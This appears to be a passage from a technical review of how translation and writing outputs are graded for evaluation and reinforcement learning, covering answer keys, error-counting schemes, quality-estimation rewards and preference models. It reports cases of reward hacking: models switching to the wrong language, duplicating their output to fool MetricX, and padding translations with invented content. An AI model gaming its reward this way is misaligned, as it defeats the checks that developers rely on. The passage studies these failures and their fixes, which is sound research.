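The trained metrics have trouble with swapped names, especially in segments with few names, where the rates rise to 38% for xCOMET and 30% for MetricX-24. This is the realistic case, since 87% of the real reference segments with a marked name error have exactly one. *REBEAL* describes swapped names as a blind spot shared by every metric, but both of these metrics still scored the clean reference higher on average, so they are at least partly sensitive to names.

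The figures for chrF and BERTScore are harder to believe. Swapping a name raised chrF by an average of 43 points out of 100. If a translation has the right name, putting a wrong one in the reference should reduce the characters they share. The rise was also largest, at 49 points, in the segments with the fewest names, and fell to 33 in those with the most. GPT-5.5, which wrote the swapped versions, may also have reworded the references and so brought them closer to the machine translations. If so, the 98% is weak evidence about names.

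The violation rate also misses the most obvious harm from a bad reference. When the reference was in the wrong language, chrF fell by 40 points on average, even though the translation was no worse. *REBEAL* counts this drop as correct behaviour because the damaged reference got the lower score. If the score were used as a reward, the model would be penalised for an error in the reference. This would do no harm in training if every output for the same input lost the same amount, since only the differences between those outputs matter, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the losses are equal.

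The closest it comes is ranking nine translation systems, first with clean references and then with damaged ones. For five of the seven types of error, at most two of the 36 system pairs changed order. Swapped names reversed up to eight pairs for chrF and up to three for xCOMET and MetricX-24. References in a third language reversed three or four pairs for the trained metrics and at most one for chrF.

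A smaller test with real mistakes was inconclusive. It scored 288 German translations in which annotators had found no error against a second human translation. The average chrF score was 59.9 where the second translation was also free of errors and 52.2 where it wasn't. But CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, also gave the second group lower scores, so those sentences may have been harder to translate.

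The 2026 round of WMT seems to contradict the idea that human references are now worse than machine translations. Kanojia and colleagues report that translations people had written from scratch came first in its human evaluation. On 1,363 shared segments, these averaged 83.7 out of 100, while the machine translations that Kanojia and colleagues had selected as substitute references averaged 78.0. The gap was 14.3 points for video transcripts and 3.6 for the other texts. The judges checked the transcript translations against the video, but the models that produced the substitutes had at most a short written description of it. There was no clear difference for software text.

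Both results can be true because a reference's rank depends on the translators, the languages and the texts. The 2024 comparison and the six pairs with human translations in 2026 share only English to German, and the two rounds used different scoring methods. Translations that lead on average can also still contain many errors. Even in 2026, machine translations corrected by hand came only eighth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments, though they came second when the averages were over documents. A grader that assumes human work is always the best available will therefore sometimes penalize a better translation.

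### Wrong keys outside translation

An LLM judge given a wrong reference answer can follow it and reject correct answers, or ignore it and rely on its own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this in question answering by replacing correct references with other answers. The judges often failed to follow the reference when it conflicted with what they knew. The paper treats this as a failure because their task was to apply the reference. In practice, ignoring the reference would protect some correct answers when the reference is wrong, but it would also let a judge's mistaken belief override an expert who was right.

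Translation may produce the opposite problem. *REBEAL* cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which LLM judges relied too much on the reference and made little use of the source. Perhaps models are more reliable on well-known facts than on how best to translate a sentence. If so, wrong reference answers do the most damage on difficult questions, where the judge is least able to correct for them and experts are most likely to make mistakes.

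The best-known dispute over an expert-written answer key concerns *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 questions by specialists in many subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The Decoder, in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reported that the benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. In response, FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

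Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the benchmark, then did its own check and revised the paper. It put the error rate at 18% on a health-focused subset, or 25% under another way of counting disagreement among experts. The two audits covered different selections of questions, so their figures don't have to match. An answer that conflicts with published research is not always wrong, because where the research is divided, a question may have two defensible answers and a key that allows only one.

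Choosing questions because models fail them makes wrong answer keys more common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that a model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly and never matches a wrong key. If the organizers keep only the questions on which the model's answer differs from the key, they keep 95 with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%. The same thing can happen when developers train a model only on questions it often fails.

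### Turning open tasks into multiple choice

The answer key for a story or an essay can be a choice between two responses instead of a single response to imitate. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 requests from existing datasets, each with one preferred and one rejected response. They showed the model both responses in random order and asked it to reason about which was better. The reward was 1 if it chose the preferred response and 0 if not. A simple program can check this choice, and the model's own writing never has to resemble the preferred response.

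Training on these questions alone made the model's responses very short, so Zhang and colleagues added some ordinary training, in which the model wrote full responses and a reward model scored them. This training used 5% of the prompts in a separate set and had a weight of 0.1. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and following instructions.

| Model | Before training | Reward model only | Multiple choice plus some reward model |
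|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The first two models reason at length before answering, and they gained more than the third, which doesn't. Extra preference data alone doesn't explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues trained the first model directly to make the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, it reached only 33.8.

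The method assumes that one response in each pair is better. If 60% of judges prefer the first of two stories and 40% prefer the second, and the answer key comes from one random judge, then choosing the first story is rewarded 60% of the time. The model therefore earns the most reward by always siding with the majority, just as it did by always giving translation A. Learning the majority's taste is an improvement over learning one author's wording, but the model gets no reward for recognizing that both stories are good.

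Zhang and colleagues also removed questions that the model answered correctly more than 85% of the time and kept those it always got wrong. This saves effort on easy questions but probably raises the share of questions whose answer key is mistaken or arbitrary.

The method's effect on variety is unclear. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the model's reasoning on creative-writing prompts, they found fewer, denser clusters than before. They interpret this as the model learning strategies that work across many prompts, but it could also mean that the model had begun to approach different prompts in much the same way.

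### When one key is good enough

Supporters of single keys can point out that an imperfect key can still be useful. Suppose 18% of a benchmark's keys are wrong at random and no model's answer matches a wrong key. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 65.6%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 57.4%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher.

More generally, a system's average score over *n* items is roughly

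$$\bar{s} = q + b + \bar{e},$$

where *q* is the quality of its work, *b* is what it gains or loses because its habits resemble or differ from those of the key's author, and *ē* is the average of all other errors. If those errors are independent, *ē* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a large enough test makes it negligible. But *b* stays the same however many items the test has. A comparison between two systems is fair if *b* is about equal for both, or if the difference in *q* is much larger than the difference in *b*.

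Results from WMT support the view that a mediocre reference can rank systems well. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF, first with their machine-made references and then with human ones. The rank correlations with human judges were 0.83 and 0.82, even though judges had rated one set of references almost six points lower than the other. This test covered only one metric and six language pairs. Freitag and colleagues likewise found a respectable correlation of 0.72 with the ordinary reference across all 22 systems, because the systems varied widely in quality. The reference ranked the best systems poorly, because they differed little in quality and differences in style could decide the order.

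The reference *b* can also favour a particular model. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the machine-made references. It got the highest chrF score against those references, but human judges ranked it eighth.

A key by a single author is also more consistent. In the example with four translations, a model that gives A is marked correct on only 40% of its attempts when a random expert writes each key, so it needs many examples to learn which translation scores best. With a single author, it gets the same verdict every time and learns faster. This consistency is useful when the developer wants the model to follow the author's habit. For example, if a company decides that all its letters should address customers as *vous*, the translations with *tu* are no longer valid for that purpose.

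Averaging protects training much less than it protects evaluation. In an evaluation, the systems are already finished, so *b* is fixed. In training, the model can raise its reward by increasing either *q* or *b*, and copying an author's habits is often easier than translating better. The method is safest when the key covers only what all valid outputs share, as with the short exam answers that Su and colleagues used, where the verifier ignored wording. If the key also fixes the wording or the interpretation, a larger training set makes the problem worse, because the model learns one translator's habits more thoroughly from a million sentences than from a thousand.

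## Counting errors instead of matching an answer

A grader can also accept any wording and look only for mistakes. Dreyer and Marcu's annotators spent hours on a sentence and still missed many of its good translations, but there are far fewer kinds of mistake. A translation can leave something out, add something, change the meaning, break a grammar rule or use the wrong tone. Supporters of this approach conclude that a grader should work from a list of possible mistakes instead of a list of possible answers.

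### When the absence of errors can stand for quality

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, stated the idea formally for virtual try-on, in which a model takes a photograph of a person and a picture of a garment and generates an image of the person wearing it. Many different images are right, since the fabric can hang in different ways and the light can vary. A sleeve of the wrong length is wrong in all of them. Ikezogwo and colleagues argue for counting errors when three conditions hold together:

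- Many outputs are equally correct.
- An output is good if it follows the instructions and has no observable errors.
- The errors fall into known kinds, and a judge can find them by inspection.

A judge looks for errors on several aspects of the output. If *E<sub>a</sub>* is the set of errors it finds on aspect *a*, and *w*(*s*) is the weight of an error of severity *s*, the score for that aspect is

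$$R_a = g\Big(\sum_{(e,s)\in E_a} w(s)\Big),$$

where *g* falls as the total rises. The reward is the average over five aspects: the garment's fit and placement, its colour and pattern, realism, lighting, and whether the person's face and surroundings stayed the same. Two flawless images get the same reward however different they look, so training has no reason to favour one over the other. A single answer key can't offer that.

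The formula failed when Ikezogwo and colleagues applied it literally. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, listed the errors in each image, and a program added up the weights, but the lists were erratic. At one point in training, the judge found no errors in 24.5% of the images and as many as 26 in others, and nearly identical images could get very different lists. Ikezogwo and colleagues then told the judge to count the errors without listing them and give only a score from 0 to 1 for each aspect, with a short summary. The table gives the weighted number of errors per image that GPT-5 found after training with each kind of reward.

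| Reward | Garment pictured flat | Garment pictured on a model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Listed errors, added up | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Written criteria | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Errors counted silently | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Silent counting ranked first, but it beat a single overall score by less than 2%. The lead was about 3% when Qwen3.6, a judge from a different model family, did the final count. The study used human annotators only to check the final measure. In 25 sets of eight images, the error count picked the annotators' favourite 60% of the time, twice as often as an overall score or written criteria did. Ikezogwo and colleagues did not ask people which trained model makes better images, and left that to future work.

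Counting errors suits virtual try-on because a shopper mostly wants a picture with nothing wrong in it. The method is harder to justify for a poem, which can be free of errors and still not worth reading. Translation falls between the two and has the longest history of being graded by errors.

### How experts count errors in a translation

The standard method is MQM, which WMT's experts also used on the human references. An annotator reads the source and the translation, highlights each error, assigns it to a category such as terminology, grammar or style, and labels it minor or major. A formula, not the annotator, computes the overall score by adding up the weights of the errors. According to *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), a segment's score is averaged over the annotators and runs from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. Many researchers negate the score so that higher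 is better.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which adapted MQM for machine translation research, makes two exceptions to the usual weights of 1 and 5. A minor punctuation error has a weight of 0.1, and a segment too garbled for annotators to identify individual errors has a weight of 25. Annotators can also mark something as neutral if their objection is purely a matter of opinion.

Three translations of "Il pleuvait des cordes, mais elle n'a pas voulu rentrer" show how the scheme works. The opening is a French idiom for heavy rain that literally means "it was raining ropes".

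| Translation | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It was raining heavily, but she refused to go home. | None | 0 |
| It was bucketting down, and still she wouldn't go home. | Misspelling of "bucketing" (minor) | −1 |
| It was raining heavily, but she wanted to go home. | Missing negation (major) | −5 |

The scheme clearly separates the mistranslation from the two acceptable versions, but it ranks the flat version above the vivid one because of a one-letter spelling mistake. An editor would correct the mistake and might well prefer the vivid version. Even after that correction, the vivid version could only tie with the flat one, because no translation can score above 0.

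An annotator could mark "raining heavily" as a minor style error because it loses the idiom, which would make the two versions equal at −1. But the plain phrase is correct English for what the French means, so the annotator would be treating a missed opportunity as a mistake.

When a reward only subtracts points for errors, training can teach a model to prefer safe wording. Suppose a plain phrase contains a minor slip 2% of the time, a bolder one 10% of the time, and each slip subtracts one point. Their average scores are −0.02 and −0.10, so the model can raise its reward by avoiding bold phrases, which is easier than learning to write them without slips.

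The ranking also depends on how many points each error takes off. Six spelling mistakes take off 6 points, so a translation that is right but badly typed ranks below one that reverses the meaning. The annotators in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) could also mark an error as critical, which took off 10 points. Marking the reversed meaning as critical would change the order. *Experts, Errors, and Context* left out that level because its definition often depends on the context and annotators were likely to disagree about which errors were critical and which were major. Both choices are reasonable, and a reward model trained on the scores will reflect whichever one the researchers made.

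### Marking errors first and scoring afterwards

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper method, ESA, in which annotators still mark errors but a formula no longer computes the score. The annotator highlights every problem in the translation and labels it minor or major, without choosing a category. Omissions get a special tag because they leave nothing to highlight. The annotator then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with all the marks still visible.

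In one example, a system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" as *eingegeben*, the German word for typing in data. The correct verb also needs a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked two places for one mistake. A formula would deduct points twice, but the annotator gave the translation 70. In another segment, the German turned a list of collards, kale and chard into cabbages, kale and lard, and the translation scored 17.

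A formula that adds up errors also tends to give longer segments lower scores. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a segment with two major errors scores −10, but if the same text and translation appeared twice in a row, the score would be −20 for the same quality. This matters more now that WMT uses whole paragraphs as segments.

To test ESA, Kocmi and colleagues collected new annotations of English-to-German translations by 12 systems and of one human translation, and compared the results with an earlier, very thorough MQM evaluation. ESA put 94.9% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the earlier evaluation, the same share as a new round of MQM. ESA needed only translators or bilingual speakers rather than the trained specialists MQM needed. When Kocmi and colleagues ignored the ESA annotators' scores and applied the MQM formula to the errors they had marked, agreement with the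 earlier evaluation fell. They suggest this was because the annotators had no MQM training.

The try-on experiment had a similar result with an AI judge instead of people. In both experiments, judges gave useful overall scores after searching for errors, but scores calculated by adding up the errors were worse. Perhaps a judge who has just found the errors can weigh them in context, which a fixed formula can't do. If so, a good error-based grader still relies on an overall judgment, and listing the errors helps mainly by making the judge read carefully.

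### Faults that nobody can point to

The third condition is that a judge can locate the errors. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested what happens when a fault has no particular location. They used English documents translated into Korean by nine systems and a human, and made mixed versions in which each segment came from a different translator. The segments stayed in order, but style, terminology and forms of names could change between them. Ten professional translators used ESA on coherent documents, mixed documents and isolated segments, producing 18,420 annotations.

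The mixed documents did no worse than the coherent ones, averaging 86.9 points to their 86.1, with 2.37 and 2.31 errors per segment. The annotators didn't mark more errors near the joins between segments either. But when Kim and colleagues showed three raters matched passages and asked which one read like the work of a single translator, the raters picked the coherent passage in 87.3% of trials.

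Scores for isolated segments accounted for 52% of the variation in scores for mixed documents but only 20% for coherent ones, so the annotators were responding to context in some way. But in ESA, annotators rate one segment at a time and have nowhere to record that a document is incoherent. None of the 14 automatic metrics that Kim and colleagues tried detected the difference either. The study covers one language pair, and its literary texts came from only two documents, so it is weak evidence about novels. MQM with extra categories for whole documents might do better. However, a model rewarded segment by segment would not be rewarded for keeping a character's way of speaking consistent from one page to the next.

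### Predicting the score from the source

Experts can't annotate every output that training produces, so developers train a model to predict the experts' scores. Quality estimation (QE) metrics learn from human ratings, as COMET does, but can score a translation using only the source text. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) reports that CometKiwi learned from professional translators' overall scores. MetricX-24 scores translations on the MQM scale, which runs from −25 to 0 with errors counted as negative points, and can also use a reference if there is one. Neither metric lists the errors. A MetricX score of −5 is an estimate that experts would deduct about five points, but the model hasn't necessarily detected a major error.

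Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that quality estimation (QE) should be the main way to judge whether a translation is faithful, not a fallback when references are missing. A reference can hide a second valid reading, as with "A straightforward man". In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's, but a reference may pick one. A grader also needs the source to catch omissions, additions and wrong names, since a fluent sentence can hide all of them.

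Gain and colleagues then tested whether metrics that receive both a source and a reference use the source. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. A translation doesn't match an unrelated source, so a metric that uses the source should score it much lower.

| Metric | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
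|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

A wrong source hardly lowered COMET's score, while a wrong reference lowered it more than ten times as much, although the translation was still correct. The newer metrics responded strongly to both, and for translation out of English, MetricX gave them about equal weight. In practice, a reference rarely belongs to a completely different sentence, so a metric has little opportunity to learn to discount one. Still, the test shows how easily a metric can rely on the reference instead of the source. Without a reference, the metric has to rely on the source, but may still use it poorly.

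### What training on QE does to a translator

A QE reward needs no human translations, which makes it attractive for languages that have few. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used MetricX-24 to train LLaMAX, an open 8-billion-parameter model that translates between about a hundred languages. With MetricX-24 as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

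The metric did not reward the model for using the right language. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the task was to translate an English sentence about USA Gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation got −2.36 from MetricX, on its scale from −25 to 0, and 97.9 out of 100 from xCOMET. The Korean may have deserved those scores as a translation, since the metrics receive the source and the output but not the requested language. MetricX gave −3.08 to an English paraphrase of the source, and −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes training without worrying about safety. A QE metric can give a perfect score to an exact copy of the source.

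A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned another trick, which was to write its translation twice. MetricX had been trained to accept inputs that joined a source, a translation and a reference, so the second copy looked like a reference that matched the translation perfectly. The smaller model eventually did this in every output, but the larger models didn't.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward, in a method they call WALAR, by adding two checks. A language identifier examines the output, and if it is in the wrong language the reward is −25, whatever MetricX makes of it. If the language is right, the reward is

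$$r = r_{\text{QE}} + 20\, r_{\text{align}}.$$

The second term measures how completely the words of the source and the translation correspond. As in BERTScore, a program pairs words with similar vectors, but here one word comes from the source and the other from the translation. The number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation gives the precision *P*, which falls when the translation adds material. Dividing by the number of words in the source instead gives the recall *R*, which falls when the translation leaves something out. The alignment score *r*<sub>align</sub> combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Before computing it, the program masks words left in another language, because copied words would align perfectly with themselves.

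The table shows results for translation from seven languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that works on pieces of words, and both quality scores use reference translations. For this test, any output in the wrong language received the minimum xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language (%) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| QE alone | 92.43 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
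| QE and language check | 3.96 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| QE, language check and word alignment | 4.44 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The language check clearly worked. Word alignment raised spBLEU by almost six points but slightly lowered xCOMET. The output lengths support the spBLEU result. References averaged 62 tokens, and the model's outputs averaged 79 without word alignment and 65 with it, so word alignment seems to have stopped the padding.

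Other judges also found an improvement over the original model. Gemini 3 Flash, which saw references, gave the original model an average rating of 57 out of 100 and the trained model 67, across more than 1,400 language directions. People compared the two models on two language pairs. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the trained model 42% of the time and the original 24%, with ties making up the rest. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the alignment term from that of the language check.

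The repair also depended on references. Liu and colleagues chose the weight of 20 after trying six values on a set with human translations. The average MetricX score was best with no alignment term, the average xCOMET score was best with a weight of 5, and spBLEU was best with a weight of 20. They followed spBLEU because training could have inflated the scores from the neural metrics. That was probably wise, but it means they used a score based on similarity to references to decide how the error-based reward would work.

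A weight of 20 is also very large. If the alignment score falls by 0.1, the reward falls by 2 points, as much as for two minor errors. A free translation could easily lose that much. "It was bucketing down" has no close match for the ropes in the French idiom, so a model might earn more by translating the ropes. WALAR could therefore make translations more literal, but nobody has tested whether it does.

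### When the model changes and the grader doesn't

*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in training a model to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. Instead of learning from marked errors, the reward model had learned to tell strong translations by GPT-4o from weak ones by the untrained model, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. Its scores kept rising during training, but GPT-4o's ratings of the same outputs improved at first and then got worse, and the translation model began to add content that wasn't in the subtitles.

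The 99.5% was misleading because the reward model had been trained only on the weak translations that the translator produced at the start. As training changed the translator's outputs, they contained kinds of mistakes that were new to the reward model. Li and colleagues therefore updated the reward model after each round of translator training, teaching it to distinguish the translator's new outputs from GPT-4o's translations.

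| Subtitle translator | GPT-4o's average rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| After round 1 | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| After round 2 | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| After round 3 | 3.53 | 66.5 |

The first retraining of the reward model helped a lot. After the next update, GPT-4o's rating fell while CometKiwi's score kept rising, so a team watching only CometKiwi would have thought all was well. GPT-4o isn't a neutral judge, because it also wrote the translations that the reward model treated as strong.

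To steady the training, Li and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. On English-to-Chinese news translation, BLEU had fallen from 33.3 after the first round to 30.1 after the third. With this change, it rose from 34.8 to 39.4, and CometKiwi also ended slightly higher. They didn't report results for this version on subtitles, for which they had no human references, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented the decline there.

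### Choosing outputs with a metric

A metric can become unreliable for evaluation even when nobody trains a model on it. A common technique is to generate, for example, 20 translations of a sentence and use a metric to choose the best. The same metric, or a related one, may then give misleading scores when used to evaluate the chosen translation, a problem that Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

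To see why this happens, suppose a metric's score is the true quality of a translation plus a random error, and that each has a standard deviation of one point among the candidates. The best-scoring of 20 candidates will on average score about 2.6 points above the mean. Half of that is quality and half is error, because a candidate can come first by being good or by being overrated. Selection therefore improves the translation by about 1.3 points, but the metric shows a gain twice as large. A second metric would show a gain of about 2.0 points if its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's errors, and the correct 1.3 only if the errors were uncorrelated.

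Pombal and colleagues found this pattern for English to Chinese translation. They used metrics to choose among 20 candidates from one model, comparing each candidate with the others as if the others were references.

| Method of choosing | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's default output | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 |

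Each metric's score rose clearly when that metric was used to choose the outputs and fell slightly when the other was used. In the other three language directions, each metric's score also rose when the other was used, as one would expect if they share errors. The fall in chrF isn't proof of worse translations, since chrF penalizes valid rewordings. Human judgments are better evidence. At WMT 2024, a system that used COMET to choose its outputs came first in every language pair on the automatic metrics, but not in the human judgments.

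Filtering training data with a metric caused less trouble. Pombal and colleagues used several metrics to each select 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, then trained a small model on each selection. Each metric tended to score its own selection highest, but the metrics mostly scored filtered sets above a random one.

For evaluation, Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction. They trained a program on translations that COMET didn't choose, to predict COMET's score from several other metrics. The predicted score then replaces COMET's own for the affected system. On the WMT24 results, this raised agreement with human rankings from 0.8277 to 0.8278, which is effectively no improvement. For comparisons with the strongest systems, agreement rose from 0.678 to 0.685. A version that used only reference-based metrics reached 0.851, and one also trained on many other systems reached 0.866.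 These last two figures are more encouraging, but they are the best of many variants tried on the same data.

### How far the repairs go

Supporters of error-based rewards can reply that these faults have ordinary remedies. A language identifier can catch output in the wrong language, a coverage check can catch padding, and retraining can update an outdated reward model. None of these fixes requires anyone to decide in advance how a sentence should be translated. Selecting outputs with a metric can also improve translations, even if the metric's scores overstate the improvement. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred translations chosen this way to a model's default output.

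The best evidence for this reply comes from Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, who trained NLLB, a dedicated translation model, with a simpler reward, the average of its CometKiwi and LaBSE scores. LaBSE measures how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. They trained NLLB to translate from English into 13 languages without showing it any translations, then used chrF++, a relative of chrF, to compare its output with human references. The chrF++ score improved for all 13 languages and both model sizes, with gains ranging from about 0.1 points to 5 points, the largest being for Traditional Chinese. People could notice only the large gains. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspected reward hacking only in the larger model's translations into Yoruba, where the COMET score fell slightly.

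So a QE reward doesn't always lead to disaster. NLLB may have been safer than LLaMAX because it starts each output with a code for the target language, which makes it harder to drift into another one. The fairly short training may also have helped. Nobody has tested either explanation directly, and the result doesn't show how a stronger model would behave under longer training, with more chances to find the grader's weak points.

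The repairs have removed faults that researchers had already found with help from a language identifier, human references or a stronger model, all of which are outside the reward. Those checks could miss subtler faults. REBEAL's metrics often missed a swapped name in a reference, and a wrong name in a translation is still in the right language and still aligns with a word in the source. An automatic check on names might catch this error, but only if researchers anticipate it.

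Repairing the grader would not, however, break the tie between a flat translation and a vivid one when both are free of errors, because even a perfect error counter would give both 0. Developers who want the more vivid translation have to reward something besides the absence of mistakes. The most direct way to find out what to reward is to show people both versions and ask which they prefer.

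## Learning a reward from people's comparisons

People who can't define good writing can often still say which of two pieces is better. A developer can collect thousands of these choices and train a model to predict them, without an answer key or list of errors. The model's score for an output serves as the reward, so a vivid translation can earn a higher reward than an equally correct but flat one if readers prefer it.

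### Turning choices into scores

Most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each output a reward *r* and assumes that the probability of a reader preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal rewards mean that readers are split evenly. A gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every reward would not change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another output's score.

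The formula works well when readers share a taste and differ only by chance. Suppose instead that 60% of readers prefer an ornate version of a passage to a plain one nine times in ten, and the other 40% prefer the plain one just as strongly. A reader picked at random chooses the ornate version with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58,$$

which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Choices from the first group alone would give a gap of 2.2 in favour of ornate prose, and choices from the second would give 2.2 in favour of plain prose. The pooled model records a mild preference that no reader has.

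If everybody slightly preferred ornate prose, the result would be the same 58%. Hardly anyone in that population would mind if a model always wrote ornately, but 40% of readers in the divided population would mind a great deal. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.32 from both populations, and that is easily enough for reinforcement learning to eliminate the plain version.

### Readers who want different things

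In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied reward models trained on pooled comparisons when hidden context affects people's choices. Hidden context is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the judge was. They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks outputs by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

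The rule can produce a surprising winner once there are three versions. Suppose 60% of readers rank the ornate version first, the plain one second and a clipped one last, while the other 40% rank the plain version first, the clipped one second and the ornate one last.

| Version | Beats ornate (%) | Beats plain (%) | Beats clipped (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
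| Plain | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| Clipped | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

The plain version gets the highest reward, although 60% of readers rank the ornate version first. Without the clipped version, which nobody ranks first, the ornate version would have gotten the highest reward. So the choice of outputs to compare can determine which style a model learns.

Plain prose may well be a fair compromise here, since it is everyone's first or second choice. But the developers never decided to compromise, and they may not know that they have. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that judges can also manipulate the result. If the judges who prefer ornate prose falsely claimed to prefer the clipped version to the plain one, the plain version's average would drop to 40% and the ornate version would win.

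A comparison also doesn't show how much the choice mattered to the judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a few badly need to know about it. A chatbot trained on pooled comparisons would learn to leave it out, even if mentioning it did more good on average. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. However, they found that the learned order does match the order of average benefit when hidden differences act as the same kind of random noise on every output. Differences in taste in prose probably don't act this way, because a reader who dislikes ornament will dislike it in passage after passage.

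Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each output instead of a single number. In one version, the model predicts a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the probability that A beats B becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model can learn the spread without knowing who made each choice. A story that half the readers love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against strong and weak rivals alike, whereas a mediocre story beats the weak ones and loses to the strong ones. This does require a range of rivals. If the data contain only the ornate and plain versions, 58% fits a small difference with little spread as well as a large difference with a wide spread.

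Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some judges had picked the more helpful of two chatbot replies and others the less harmful one. The text of a reply explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness choices and 77% for the harmlessness choices, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two. This drop showed that the method had detected the mixture, although its input didn't include which instruction each judge had followed.

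The spread of a distributional model's predictions can be used to make the reward more cautious, by scoring each reply near the bottom of its predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time when it used its average prediction, but only 13% of the time with the cautious scoring. Its accuracy at choosing the more helpful reply stayed at 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Such caution makes sense for safety, but in fiction it would favour stories that nobody hates over stories that some readers love. For creative work, the spread is probably more useful as a warning that readers are divided.

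### Comparisons in translation metrics

Translation researchers turned to comparisons mainly because judges' absolute ratings are inconsistent. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, trained a metric with the Bradley–Terry formula on ratings from WMT. They didn't ask anyone to make new comparisons. They took pairs of translations of the same source and treated the one with the higher rating as the winner. The loss for each pair is

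$$-\log \sigma\,(r^{+} - r^{-} - m),$$

where *σ* is now the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, *r*<sup>+</sup> and *r*<sup>−</sup> are the rewards of the better and worse translation, and *m* is the difference between their human ratings. A large difference in ratings therefore demands a large gap in rewards. At first the rewards kept growing, because widening a gap in the right direction always lowers the loss. Tan and Monz stopped this with a penalty on rewards above 3 or below −3.

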